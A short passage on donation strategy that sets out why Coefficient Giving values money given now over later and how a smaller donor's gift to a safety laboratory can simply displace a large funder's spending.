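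Organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so Coefficient Giving thinks that money a group receives today is worth more than the same amount in two years. This applies most strongly in small fields, where groups would struggle to spend a sudden increase in donations well.

What a smaller donor achieves also depends on what a large funder would do without them. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded in full. The laboratory gets no extra money, and the donation in effect pays for whatever Coefficient Giving supports next. The donor may achieve more by finding a project that large funders have not had time to assess, such as a first salary for someone studying the legal status of digital minds.
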